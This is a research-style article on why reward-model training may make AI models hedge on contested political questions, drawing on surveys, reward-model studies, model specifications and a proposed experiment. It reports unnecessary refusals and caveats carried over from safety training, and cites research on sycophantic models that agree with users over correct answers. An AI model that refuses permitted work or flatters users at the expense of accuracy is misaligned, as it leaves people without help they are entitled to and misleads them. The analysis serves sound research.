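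If developers keep only the majority's label for each pair, H has to beat both A and B in direct votes to come first. At a consistency factor of 25, A beats H by about 51 to 49, so A comes first under majority labels. H still comes first if the developers train on every label.

The starting model then has to give H often enough for its lead to matter. After training, the assistant gives H more often than A if

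r(H) − r(A) > β · ln(π_start(A) / π_start(H))

In the strength-of-feeling example, the scores differ by about 0.24. At β = 0.1, H can overtake A even if it starts out up to 11 times rarer. At β = 1, H can start out only about 1.3 times rarer and still overtake A, so a strongly penalised assistant will hedge mainly if it already hedged before the reward model influenced it.

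## Whether people themselves prefer balanced answers

Suppose someone who wants the voting age lowered to 16 has to choose between an answer that argues for the change and one that presents both sides. If she picks the answer that argues for her side, and opponents of the change pick the one that argues for theirs, a both-sides answer can earn the highest reward only because the reward model pools their choices. If she picks the both-sides answer, she likes balance for its own sake, and a reward model trained on her choices alone would favour it too. Other comparisons are less informative, since she would probably pick a both-sides answer over an argument against the change whether or not she likes balance for its own sake.

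The averaging hypothesis holds only if most people prefer answers they agree with to balanced ones. If they prefer balanced answers, assistants would still hedge even with a separate reward model for each user.

### How each side rates a balanced answer

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* comes close to this test. The researchers chose 20 policy issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for a policy to strongly against it, and lightly edited them. They then collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence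 about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

The 7,434 U.S. participants each stated a position on four issues and read one randomly chosen answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements about the answer or the model, and the researchers released the 208,152 ratings as the PARETO dataset. The table shows ratings of the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). "Conservative" and "liberal" refer to a participant's position on the issue in question. The last column averages the two sides with equal weight.

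| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Both sides pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.655 |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.645 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.605 |

The balanced answer had the highest pooled average, but neither side liked it best. On average, each side rated it 0.06 lower than the answer on its own side and 0.21 higher than the answer on the other side. The conservative answer had the highest approval among conservatives on 17 of the 20 issues, and the liberal answer had the highest approval among liberals on 14. The balanced answer came first on only one issue for each side.

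A developer who scored these answers by one side's average approval would therefore usually get a partisan assistant. The balanced answer scores higher only when the average includes the other side's ratings, as expected under the averaging hypothesis. With these averages, a one-sided answer has higher pooled approval only if its own side makes up more than about 78% of the raters.

Answers with one paragraph per side have a much smaller lead over ordinary answers. Claude's default comes within 0.015 of them in pooled approval, so that measure gives a developer little reason to insist on the format.

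The researchers' own measure is stricter than a pooled average. They call an answer neutral if it achieves "maximum equal approval". To find that answer, they first keep the answers on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. They then pick the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. The balanced answer met this standard on 12 of the 20 issues. Because the standard selects for equal approval, this result shows how evenly the balanced answer spreads approval, but it can't show that anyone likes that answer best.

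### People who object to hearing both sides

On some issues, balance lowers approval by much more than 0.06. Besides the 26% drop among conservatives on abortion, liberals' approval was 14% lower for a balanced answer on cutting police funding than for one that took their side. Here too, the balanced answers gave each side its own paragraph, so the researchers attributed these drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

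Participants complained of false both-sidesism more often about balanced answers than about the models' defaults, and they found the balanced answers less clear and coherent. But they disliked only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of defaults and 14% of one-sided answers. They liked 42% of balanced answers and 34% of one-sided ones. An answer counted as disliked if a participant's average over all seven ratings was 0.25 or lower, and as liked if it was at least 0.75.

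These rates may overstate how popular balance is, because the figures for one-sided answers combine readers who agreed with them and readers who didn't. Readers who disagreed presumably account for most of the 14%. The averages in the table are a better guide to how someone compares a balanced answer with one on their own side.

The wording of the question also changes the result. When participants rated whether an answer was fair, instead of whether they approved of it, the average rating for the balanced answer was at most 2% lower than for their own side's answer. People judged an answer that argued only their own case to be about as fair as one that gave both, so annotators told to reward fairness would have little reason to mark balanced answers down or up.

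### What single ratings leave open

Each participant rated only one answer per issue, so the 0.74 and 0.68 averages come from different people, and quite different mixes of individual preferences could have produced them. One step on the five-point scale equals 0.25. The average would fall by 0.06 if 24% of conservatives rated the balanced answer one step lower than their own side's and the rest rated the two the same. It would fall by the same amount if 45% rated the balanced answer one step lower, 21% rated it one step higher, and the rest rated the two the same.

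No conservative in the first population prefers balance, but a fifth of those in the second do, which was enough to decide the outcome in one of the three-answer cases in the previous section. We can't tell these populations apart from the survey. Dividing each issue into two sides makes this even harder, because someone who thinks abortion should be legal in most cases is grouped with someone who thinks it should be legal in all cases.

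The researchers also did not train a reward model on these ratings, so approval may not translate into reward. A model trained to predict the ratings directly would probably favour balanced answers, because it would learn something close to the pooled average. A Bradley-Terry model, which learns from choices, would rank the larger side's answer first if the two sides behaved like the firm camps in the previous section.

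Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), describes 180,126 assessments by 10,007 respondents, who saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent, respondents found them more neutral, and Republicans reported slightly more interest in using the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that reported satisfaction rose.

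This is weak evidence that people prefer balance. Republicans who thought the usual answers leaned left were in effect comparing a neutral answer with one from the other side, and both explanations predict that they would prefer the neutral one. A rise in interest among Democrats would be stronger evidence, because they would be choosing a neutral answer over one that favored their side.

### One person's ratings of several answers

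In PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings, the same person rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses these ratings to estimate which features of an answer people reward. It covers 7,978 conversations, in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. Roughly 30% of the conversations were about a controversial topic, and roughly another 30% were about the participant's values.

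The model they fitted is, in simplified form,

rating = α(conversation) + Σ β · feature + effects of the AI model and screen position + error

The constant α accounts for everything that the answers in one conversation share, including the topic and how generous the rater is. Each β is then the difference in rating associated with a feature when the rater, the prompt and the other features stay the same. The researchers measured some features by counting phrases on a list, including "viewpoint markers", which introduce different views, and "caution markers", which are warnings and caveats. They measured length by word count and relevance by the similarity between answer and prompt.

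Length had the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than its competitors got 5.56 more points. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93. Caution markers made almost no difference, at 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.16. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered the rating by 2.14 points, but the penalty was about 1.2 points smaller in conversations on controversial topics.

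Of these features, viewpoint markers come closest to measuring balance. In later turns, where participants chose between two answers from one model, these markers added 0.01 points, while length still added 1.84 and refusal language still subtracted 0.81. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of an AI summarising multiple viewpoints at 76 out of 100 on average. This placed it fifth of seven qualities, well behind being helpful and factual. People may want several viewpoints in general without favouring answers that use phrases to introduce them.

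The estimate of 0.01 doesn't settle whether people prefer balanced answers. An answer can set out both sides without using any phrase on the list, or use many of them and still take a side. Some raters may also reward these phrases while others penalise them, so that their preferences cancel out in the estimate. The calculation also holds length fixed, so if people like both-sides answers because they are long and seem thorough, it attributes that preference to length. Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer answers as covering more viewpoints, and that length was about as strongly associated with this perception as the viewpoint markers were.

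PRISM doesn't record participants' positions on each topic, so researchers can't use it to check whether someone preferred a balanced answer to one on their own side. It does suggest how much people's choices depend on shared tastes. A single model of everyone's ratings correctly predicted which of two answers a new participant would rate higher in 65.8% of pairs. Adding personal information, such as stated priorities or earlier ratings, raised this by 0.13 percentage points at best, while a better shared model raised it by 1.11. Participants did differ in lasting ways, including in how much they minded refusals, but Chen and colleagues had only about six conversations per participant, too few to estimate those differences well enough to use them. For a prompt about abortion, knowing someone's view on abortion might improve predictions far more than knowing these general priorities.

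Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found a similar contrast in how well a reward model predicts people's choices. They trained a small Llama-based reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM's participants, so they could compare its predictions for each pair of answers with and without that pair in the training data. The model predicted choices most reliably, even for people it had not trained on, when the pairs involved long, neutral answers that did what the user asked. Pairs with non-neutral answers on charged political topics were harder to predict, and Verhoeven and colleagues think this is because the preferred answer depends on the user's own stance.

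This is consistent with opposed tastes cancelling out and shared ones remaining. A preference for long, neutral, compliant answers carries over between groups of raters, but a preference for a particular stance does not. Verhoeven and colleagues describe these findings as tentative. Neutrality appeared together with length and compliance, so the model may have learned to reward long answers that happened to be neutral. PRISM's answers also come from late-2023 models, many of which refused more readily than current models do.

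### Raters and reward models dislike admitted doubt

Surveys of political answers are weak evidence of how people react to epistemic hedges, which express doubt about a fact. The evidence on these hedges points the other way, and critics say RLHF makes assistants overconfident. In *The Polite Liar*, an essay based on philosophy and earlier research, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters prefer fluent, complete answers and mark down admissions of ignorance, so models learn to sound knowledgeable. His example is an assistant that says a package should arrive in three to five business days although it has no access to shipping data.

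In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score differently worded answers to questions about capital cities. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers that expressed certainty 0.82, and answers that expressed doubt −1.86. In the human judgements used to train the model, annotators chose texts that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than ones that expressed certainty. They also preferred plain texts to those that expressed certainty, so they disliked doubt but did not especially like certainty.

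Someone who wants an answer can reasonably dislike doubt. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers to trivia questions nearly 90% of the time, but when the assistant sounded unsure, they preferred to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Accurate hedges were still useful. When the assistant expressed doubt only when it was wrong, participants learned within about 20 questions to judge almost perfectly when to rely on it.

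Later work has found the same dislike of doubt in newer systems. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, among them the OpenAssistant model and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They took questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers. In their view a good reward model should rank the answers to a question in this order:

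correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five models reversed the last step, ranking direct wrong answers above hedged wrong answers. They also chose the correct answer less often when it was the hedged one, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Much of this penalty seems to be a reaction to wording. Fein and colleagues found a direction p in the reward models' hidden states that separates hedged answers from direct ones with the same content. They removed it from each hidden state h before the model computed a score:

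h_new = h − (p · h) p

After that, the models preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and hedged answers where that ranking had been wrong. The models had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but a general bias against doubtful language had masked it.

Votes by the public show a weaker version of the same aversion. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, studied data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for one. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and then measured how closely these judgements matched the votes:

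strength = relevance × (p − 0.5) / 0.5

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer showed more of the trait, and p is the share of those pairs in which the voter chose that answer. More confident statements had a strength of 0.10, which would mean voters chose the more confident answer 55% of the time if every pair had differed in confidence. Admitting limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05, the same as refusing to answer, and an avoidant tone had −0.07.

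These effects are small and correlational. Voters also favoured answers that the language model rated as more factually correct, with a strength of 0.11, and correct answers may well sound more confident. The preference for longer answers had a strength of 0.16, so length mattered more to voters than confidence, as it did to participants in PRISM.

### How balance and confidence can both earn reward

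Annotators can prefer balanced answers about abortion and confident answers about capital cities without contradicting themselves. For someone who asks for the capital of Australia, "I think it's Canberra" is less useful than "Canberra". Nearly everyone has that preference, whatever their politics, so it remains when a developer pools their choices. On abortion, opposed reactions to a one-sided answer largely cancel out, and the balanced answer does well because both sides find it acceptable.

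A both-sides answer also needn't express any doubt. "Supporters say that 16-year-olds who pay tax should have a vote, and opponents say that they lack experience" confidently describes what people believe without taking a side. "I'm not sure, but I think the voting age should probably be 16" takes a side and sounds doubtful. If the same tastes apply to political answers, the first answer would keep most of the approval that balance earns and avoid the penalty for doubt, while the second would put off opponents of the change and some supporters too.

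Reward models may not make this distinction as clearly as people do. Fein and colleagues tested an explicit admission of uncertainty in answers to factual questions. Reward models might also score phrases such as "some argue" or "it could be said" lower, even when a balanced answer contains no real doubt. In that case, an answer that readers approve of would lose reward because of its wording. To test this, researchers would have to score balanced answers with and without such phrases while keeping the arguments the same.

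People in these studies prefer only part of the hedged voice. Those on both sides tend to approve of an answer that states the substance of each position, and they prefer longer answers, which have room to do this. They give little or no credit for caveats, at least in PRISM, and they mark down refusals, disclaimers and avoidance. Raters' preferences therefore do not easily explain why an assistant calls abortion a complex topic and recommends consulting several sources, whether or not a developer pools their choices. Raters were more tolerant of refusal language on controversial topics, but this would at most allow an existing tendency to deflect to persist.

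## Other explanations for hedged answers, and how to tell them apart

Raters mark down disclaimers and evasions, yet OpenAI (2025) includes such an answer as an example to follow in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. When a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, the assistant replies that it has no opinion, offers to present varying perspectives and asks why the user wants to know.

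A developer could produce the hedged voice even if all its annotators agreed. It might aim for hedged answers in training, use example answers that already hedge, teach caution too broadly in safety training, or instruct AI judges to reward balance.

### Written rules on neutrality

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI wants the assistant to "assume an objective point of view" by default. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". On topics with several sides, it should make the strongest case for each and give more space to views that are more widely accepted and better supported by evidence. The approved answer on raising taxes for the wealthy has almost exactly the same format as the balanced answers in the approval survey, with a paragraph for, a paragraph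 against and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

The rule has limits. The assistant should call genocide and slavery wrong. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should say yes, and OpenAI lists the answer "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives" as a violation. The assistant shouldn't avoid a topic for being controversial, and it should argue for a three-storey limit on city buildings if a user asks it to.

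A written rule with these limits would account for the selective hedging that assistants show in tests.

OpenAI's rule on objectivity dates from the first Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. OpenAI (2024) explained at the time that fixed rules were unsuited to controversial topics, so it let developers and users override the default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two further updates to the Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to the rule.

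Anthropic has a similar policy in Claude's constitution, its main statement of how Claude should behave. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes the passage, under which Claude should "err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions" and generally keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. In its November 2025 post on political bias, Anthropic says it trains Claude to be even-handed and tests it against that standard.

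Governments can also add pressure. According to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors in July 2025, and AI companies reacted by tuning their models against neutrality evaluations. The paper cites evaluations by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and criticises all three for opaque methods, for considering only the American liberal-conservative divide, and for not checking their results against human ratings. Even an evaluation that measures neutrality badly can affect a model, because developers who tune a model to improve its score will get whatever the evaluation rewards.

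The White House requirement can't be the origin of the hedged voice, since OpenAI published its default 14 months earlier. Even that default may be too recent to explain it, because Bhatia and colleagues cite OpenAI material from 2023 when they describe GPT-3.5 as prone to neutral, refusal-like answers. OpenAI may have given its annotators similar instructions before it published any, in which case the Model Spec recorded an existing practice.

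A rule also has no effect until someone trains a model on it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as an interface, "not an implementation". OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and concedes that training can fall behind the Spec or contradict it.

Companies with similar rules also get different results. In the Swedish election test, OpenAI's model was mostly neutral on more than twice as many propositions as Anthropic's. Many of the prompts asked for persuasive writing, and under OpenAI's Model Spec the model should argue the requested side in such cases. Its neutrality on those prompts seems to go beyond what the Model Spec requires, so something else in its training probably contributed.

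### Example answers that already hedge

If the example answers about immigration used in supervised fine-tuning present both sides, the model learns to do the same, even if no one compares two answers.

Bhatia and colleagues traced this process in four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 value questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and sampled five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time.

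For a topic T and a stance s, they define the drift during a stage of training as

M(s, T) = v_end(s, T) − v_start(s, T)

where v is the average probability of that stance.

Models drifted toward the most common stance in their fine-tuning examples. Of the WildChat conversations relevant to the 11 topics, 72.3% were neutral, and fine-tuning on WildChat made the smaller Llama model much more neutral on immigration. Of the relevant Alpaca examples, 67% were supportive, and fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the same model's support for immigration by 0.15. Both datasets were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer can pass on a habit of hedging without intending to.

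Preference training changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues suggest this is because the winning and losing answers in the two public datasets they used usually took much the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. They call this a low "value gap". If both answers to a question about abortion are neutral, annotators' choices between them don't show whether neutrality is good. The disagreements that Zhang and colleagues catalogued were also mostly about style. This is a problem for the averaging hypothesis, because opposed camps can affect how a reward model scores hedging only if the data includes comparisons where their opposing views affect which answer they choose.

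Of the two datasets, only Anthropic's HH has human labels. AI systems labeled UltraFeedback, so training on it provides little evidence about disagreement among human annotators. Commercial datasets may contain far more comparisons between opposing stances than either dataset.

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a related test on much larger models in 2026. They took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, fine-tuned them on Google's usual mixture of examples, and compared them with the production versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models scored very close to the production versions on tests of moral dilemmas, unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. The researchers hadn't expected this and caution against assuming that it holds for other model families.

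None of their tests measured neutrality on political questions. But unnecessary refusal is a related behaviour, and if it comes almost entirely from fine-tuning in Gemini models, hedging may too. A reward model would then account for little of the hedging, at least in those models.

This explanation doesn't account for why the examples themselves hedge. WildChat's came from GPT-3.5, which had already been through preference training, and a human writer may be following a company rule. A model can therefore start to hedge during fine-tuning even if fine-tuning isn't the original reason. The habit may also be hard to trace to particular examples. Google DeepMind reports in a follow-up post that removing examples with an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly, so a developer who deleted every hedged answer might still get a model that hedges.

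### Caution carried over from safety training

Developers also train assistants to avoid harm. An annotator asked to pick the less harmful of two answers will often choose the one that refuses, adds a warning or commits to less. If the reward model doesn't receive the criterion behind each choice, it can reward the same caution in answers to ordinary questions about abortion.

Suppose that annotators who judge helpfulness choose a hedged answer over a one-sided one 45% of the time, and those who judge harmlessness choose it 80% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the hedged answer wins 62.5% of its comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model then scores it about 0.51 higher, although the annotators judging helpfulness slightly preferred the one-sided answer. These numbers are invented, but HH does combine the two criteria. This explanation is only partly a rival to the averaging hypothesis, because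 it also depends on pooling. But it pools judgments made under two different instructions, so it could apply even if all the annotators shared the same politics.

The available evidence for this explanation is thin. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a WildChat-tuned Llama model on HH, its stances on abortion stayed about the same under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as well as under DPO and a DPO variant called SimPO. But fine-tuning had already made the model's answers largely neutral, which limited how much more neutral they could become. The test also didn't isolate the effect of the harmlessness comparisons. A better test would start from the Alpaca-tuned model, which takes sides more often, and train it on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately.

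Some caution comes from explicit rules. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should inform users about legal, medical and financial matters without giving definitive advice, and it should add a short disclaimer. When a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, the approved response is for the assistant to decline to give direct financial advice and offer to help the user think it through. This sounds like a hedge on a political question, but the assistant is cautious because licensed professionals should give such advice, whether or not anyone disagrees about the stock.

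OpenAI has been trying to reduce unwanted caution. In September 2025, it replaced its refusal style with "safe completion", which it expected to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful. In March 2026, it announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would cut unnecessary caveats and dead ends, in response to user feedback. If leftover caution were the main cause of political neutrality, we might expect these changes to have made OpenAI's models less neutral. The OpenAI model in the Swedish test was still the most neutral of the six that summer, but there is no comparable result from before the changes to show whether it had become less neutral.

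Safety training also can't easily explain the hedged steak advice from Tam's aligned Llama model, since annotators are unlikely to have found a firm recommendation dangerous.

### AI judges and rubrics that reward balance

A developer who uses a language model as a judge can simply include balance among the criteria. Suppose a rubric asks the judge to rate accuracy, clarity and fair treatment of opposing views from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average:

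| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Opposing views | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Both-sides | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.87 |

If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained assistant gives the both-sides answer about ten times as often as the one-sided answer. This example has no annotators, so there is no disagreement to average.

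Developers already have the necessary tools. Anthropic's automated grader checks whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, and OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's requirements as possible. A company can use either evaluation to choose between versions of a model without turning it into a reward. Anthropic's post and OpenAI's Spec show which behaviour the companies train towards, but not how much hedging a judge's scores cause.

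This explanation can account for deflection better than human preferences can. Some AI graders rate an answer as even-handed when it only calls the issue complex. Training on their scores would reward such answers, which human raters tend to mark down. A rubric that required the substance of each position would penalize them.

Whether rubrics lead to hedging depends on what they reward and how the judge interprets them. DeepSeek relies on rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify, yet V4 Pro was mostly neutral on only 11 of the Swedish propositions. *SpecEval* (2025) presents a way to audit this by checking whether a developer's written specification, its model's answers and the same model's verdicts as a judge are consistent. If a model interprets "present both sides" as "never reach a conclusion" when it judges, the next model trained on its verdicts will learn that interpretation.

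### Why released models can't settle the question

In a commercial assistant, these causes rarely act separately. Suppose a company adopts a rule of political neutrality and includes it in the annotators' instructions. A supporter and an opponent of voting at 16 would then both choose the both-sides answer, as instructed. The reward model would score that answer highest, and a researcher examining it later would find a clear preference for balance and no sign of disagreement. The same rule would probably guide the people who write example answers and the engineers who draft rubrics. Anthropic states in its January 2026 constitution that it aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with the document.

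The public also influences the Model Spec. OpenAI revises it as it learns about users' preferences, and has changed some of the text in response to public input. The Spec's neutrality rule might reflect a judgement about what a divided public will accept. If so, disagreement would have caused the hedging through a decision by the company's staff rather than through the averaging of annotators' preferences into one reward.

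Outsiders also see only part of the guidance. Anthropic gives Claude supplementary guidelines on particular subjects, and OpenAI's Spec omits some internal policy distinctions and most training details.

A test on released models could still change how likely each explanation is. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that the main failing of preference-trained assistants is that they tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. It cites research in which human raters, and reward models trained on their judgements, sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one that didn't.

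If annotators do reward agreement with their own views, a reward model can learn to favour answers that match the user's view when the prompt reveals it. When the prompt gives no clue, the view is hidden context, and pooling may favour a both-sides answer. An assistant shaped by pooled disagreement should then side with users who reveal their views and hedge with users who don't. Under OpenAI's rule, however, only an explicit instruction should override the default, so a remark about attending a pro-life march shouldn't change an answer about abortion.

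An assistant that stayed balanced in both conditions would fit the written rule better, while one that switched sides would fit the averaging hypothesis better. Switching sides wouldn't prove that hypothesis, since assistants could also learn to agree with users from their example answers. The Swedish prompts can't serve as this test because calling a proposal a bad idea in a writing request comes close to explicitly asking the assistant to argue against it.

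### An experiment that could separate the causes

To isolate the effect of pooling, researchers would change only whose choices train the reward model. They would start from one fine-tuned model that argues for, argues against and presents both sides about equally often. For each of several hundred contested questions, they would prepare one answer of each kind, matched for length, tone and factual detail, so that a shared preference for thorough answers couldn't decide the result.

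For each question, the researchers would then recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents. Everyone would judge all three pairs of answers and be asked to pick the answer they would rather receive, with no mention of fairness. The researchers would train three reward models on equal amounts of data: one on supporters' choices, one on opponents' choices and one on half of each. They would use each reward model to train a copy of the same starting model, with the same algorithm and the same β. Finally, people who didn't know which assistant had written which answer would classify the answers to new questions that didn't reveal the user's view.

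If h is the share of an assistant's answers that are hedged, the effect of pooling is

h_pool − ½ (h_for + h_against)

The strength-of-feeling example, with its consistency factor of 10, gives a rough idea of how large a difference to expect. With β at 0.1, an assistant trained on one camp would hedge about 0.1% of the time, and one trained on two equal camps about 97% of the time. With β at 1, the figures would be about 32% and 43%, a difference researchers could easily miss in a small experiment. They should therefore try several values of β.

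The rival causes predict little or no difference between the assistants, because they would affect all three alike:

| Cause | Trained on one camp's choices | Trained on both camps' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled disagreement | Argues that camp's side | Hedges much more |
| Shared taste for balance | Hedges | Hedges about as often |
| Written rules | Hedges only if the instructions or examples call for neutrality | The same |
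| Example answers | Hedges about as often as the starting model | The same |
| Safety caution | Hedges on sensitive topics if harmlessness comparisons are added | The same |
| AI judge or rubric | Hedges if a judge that rewards balance replaces the annotators | The same |

Varying the size of the camps would make the test more demanding. If pooling causes the hedging, the rate of hedged answers should fall as the annotators become more one-sided. The other explanations give no reason to expect a change.

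The researchers could measure the rival causes by repeating the experiment and adding one cause at a time. They might tell the annotators to reward fairness, start with a model fine-tuned on WildChat, mix in harmlessness comparisons, or replace the annotators with an AI judge. If fairness instructions raised hedging by 40 points and pooling raised it by 5, for example, the developer's policy would matter more than pooling under those conditions. The causes might also interact, since a model that already hedges gives the reward more hedged answers to reinforce.

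Bhatia and colleagues have carried out part of this design. They had a Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics. In one condition the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other the opposing answer was, as if each camp had labelled the data alone. But no condition combined the two sets of labels, and no pair included a both-sides answer. A pooled condition with equal numbers of each label would not have been enough, because the two answers to each prompt would have received equal scores, and a both-sides answer could have scored higher only through extrapolation.

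Their results show what could go wrong in the full experiment. With DPO, training on supportive winners raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53, while training on opposing winners moved it only partway towards opposition. With PPO, support changed by 0.00 after training on supportive winners and by −0.02 after training on opposing winners, probably because the penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Researchers therefore need to confirm that the assistants trained on a single camp argue for that camp before comparing them with the pooled one. Under those PPO settings, a pooled assistant would probably have stayed close to its starting point too, and researchers could have mistaken the effect of a strong penalty for evidence against the averaging explanation.

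## Predicting a distribution of scores instead of one

A single score doesn't show how much people disagree about an answer. An answer that everyone finds fairly good can get the same score as one that most people love and the rest dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL) to distinguish these cases. In DPL, the reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each answer, which should be narrow for the first answer and wide for the second.

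A developer then has to decide what to do with the width, and some of the options would make an assistant hedge more.

### Two forms of the distribution

In the mean-and-variance form of DPL, the reward model outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) for each answer a, and these define a bell curve. To predict a comparison, imagine drawing one score from each answer's curve and picking the answer with the higher draw. The chance that a wins is

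P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If the annotator chose a, the loss is −ln of this probability.

Suppose answer a has a mean score of 1, answer b has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The model then predicts a 92% chance that a wins, and the loss is 0.08 if it does and 2.54 if it doesn't. Raising a's standard deviation to 2 lowers its chance to 69%, which increases the loss to 0.38 if a wins but reduces it to 1.16 if a loses. The reduction is much larger than the increase, so training widens an answer's distribution if the answer loses to weak alternatives and beats strong ones more often than expected from its mean.

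In the categorical form, the developer fixes a series of evenly spaced scores u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ, and the reward model outputs a probability for each. When an annotator prefers a to b,

loss = −ln Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) · p(uⱼ | b) · w(i, j)

where w(i, j) is 1 if uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. Suppose the possible scores are 0, 1 and 2. If a one-sided answer has a 70% chance of scoring 2 and a 30% chance of scoring 0, and a both-sides answer always scores 1, the one-sided answer wins 70% of the time. The categorical form can represent two camps as two peaks, which a bell curve can't.

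### Disagreement and lack of data

The spread in DPL is supposed to measure hidden context, such as disagreement between annotators, rather than a shortage of data. Suppose 1,000 people rate an answer, and half give it 0 and half give it 1. The standard deviation of the ratings is 0.5, and the standard error of their average is about 0.016. With a million people, the standard error would be close to zero, but the standard deviation would still be 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that DPL needn't converge to a single score for an answer even with unlimited data.

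A trained reward model may still mix up disagreement among annotators with its own uncertainty. If it is too small to tell which of two proofs is correct, experts' unanimous choices will be as hard for it to predict as annotators' split choices on abortion. In both cases it can reduce its loss by predicting wider distributions.

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a standard statistic from regression:

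r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + average of σ(a)²)

The first term is the variance of the mean scores across answers. If that variance is 3 and the average squared spread is 1, r² is 0.75, and DPL attributes the remaining quarter of the variation to hidden context.

### The first test of DPL

Anthropic's HH dataset was a convenient test because its main source of hidden context, the criterion behind each label, is known. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained DPL models on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data and both combined, without indicating which criterion applied.

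| Training data | r², mean-and-variance form | r², categorical form |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Combining the criteria lowered r² in both forms, as it should. But on the helpfulness data, one form attributes 11% of the variation to hidden context and the other 37%. A developer can use r² to compare datasets within one form, but a single value isn't very informative.

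The researchers also checked how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one. They scored answers either in the ordinary way or by the 0.01 quantile, the score that the model predicts an answer will exceed 99% of the time. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model's scores matched annotators' judgments of which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

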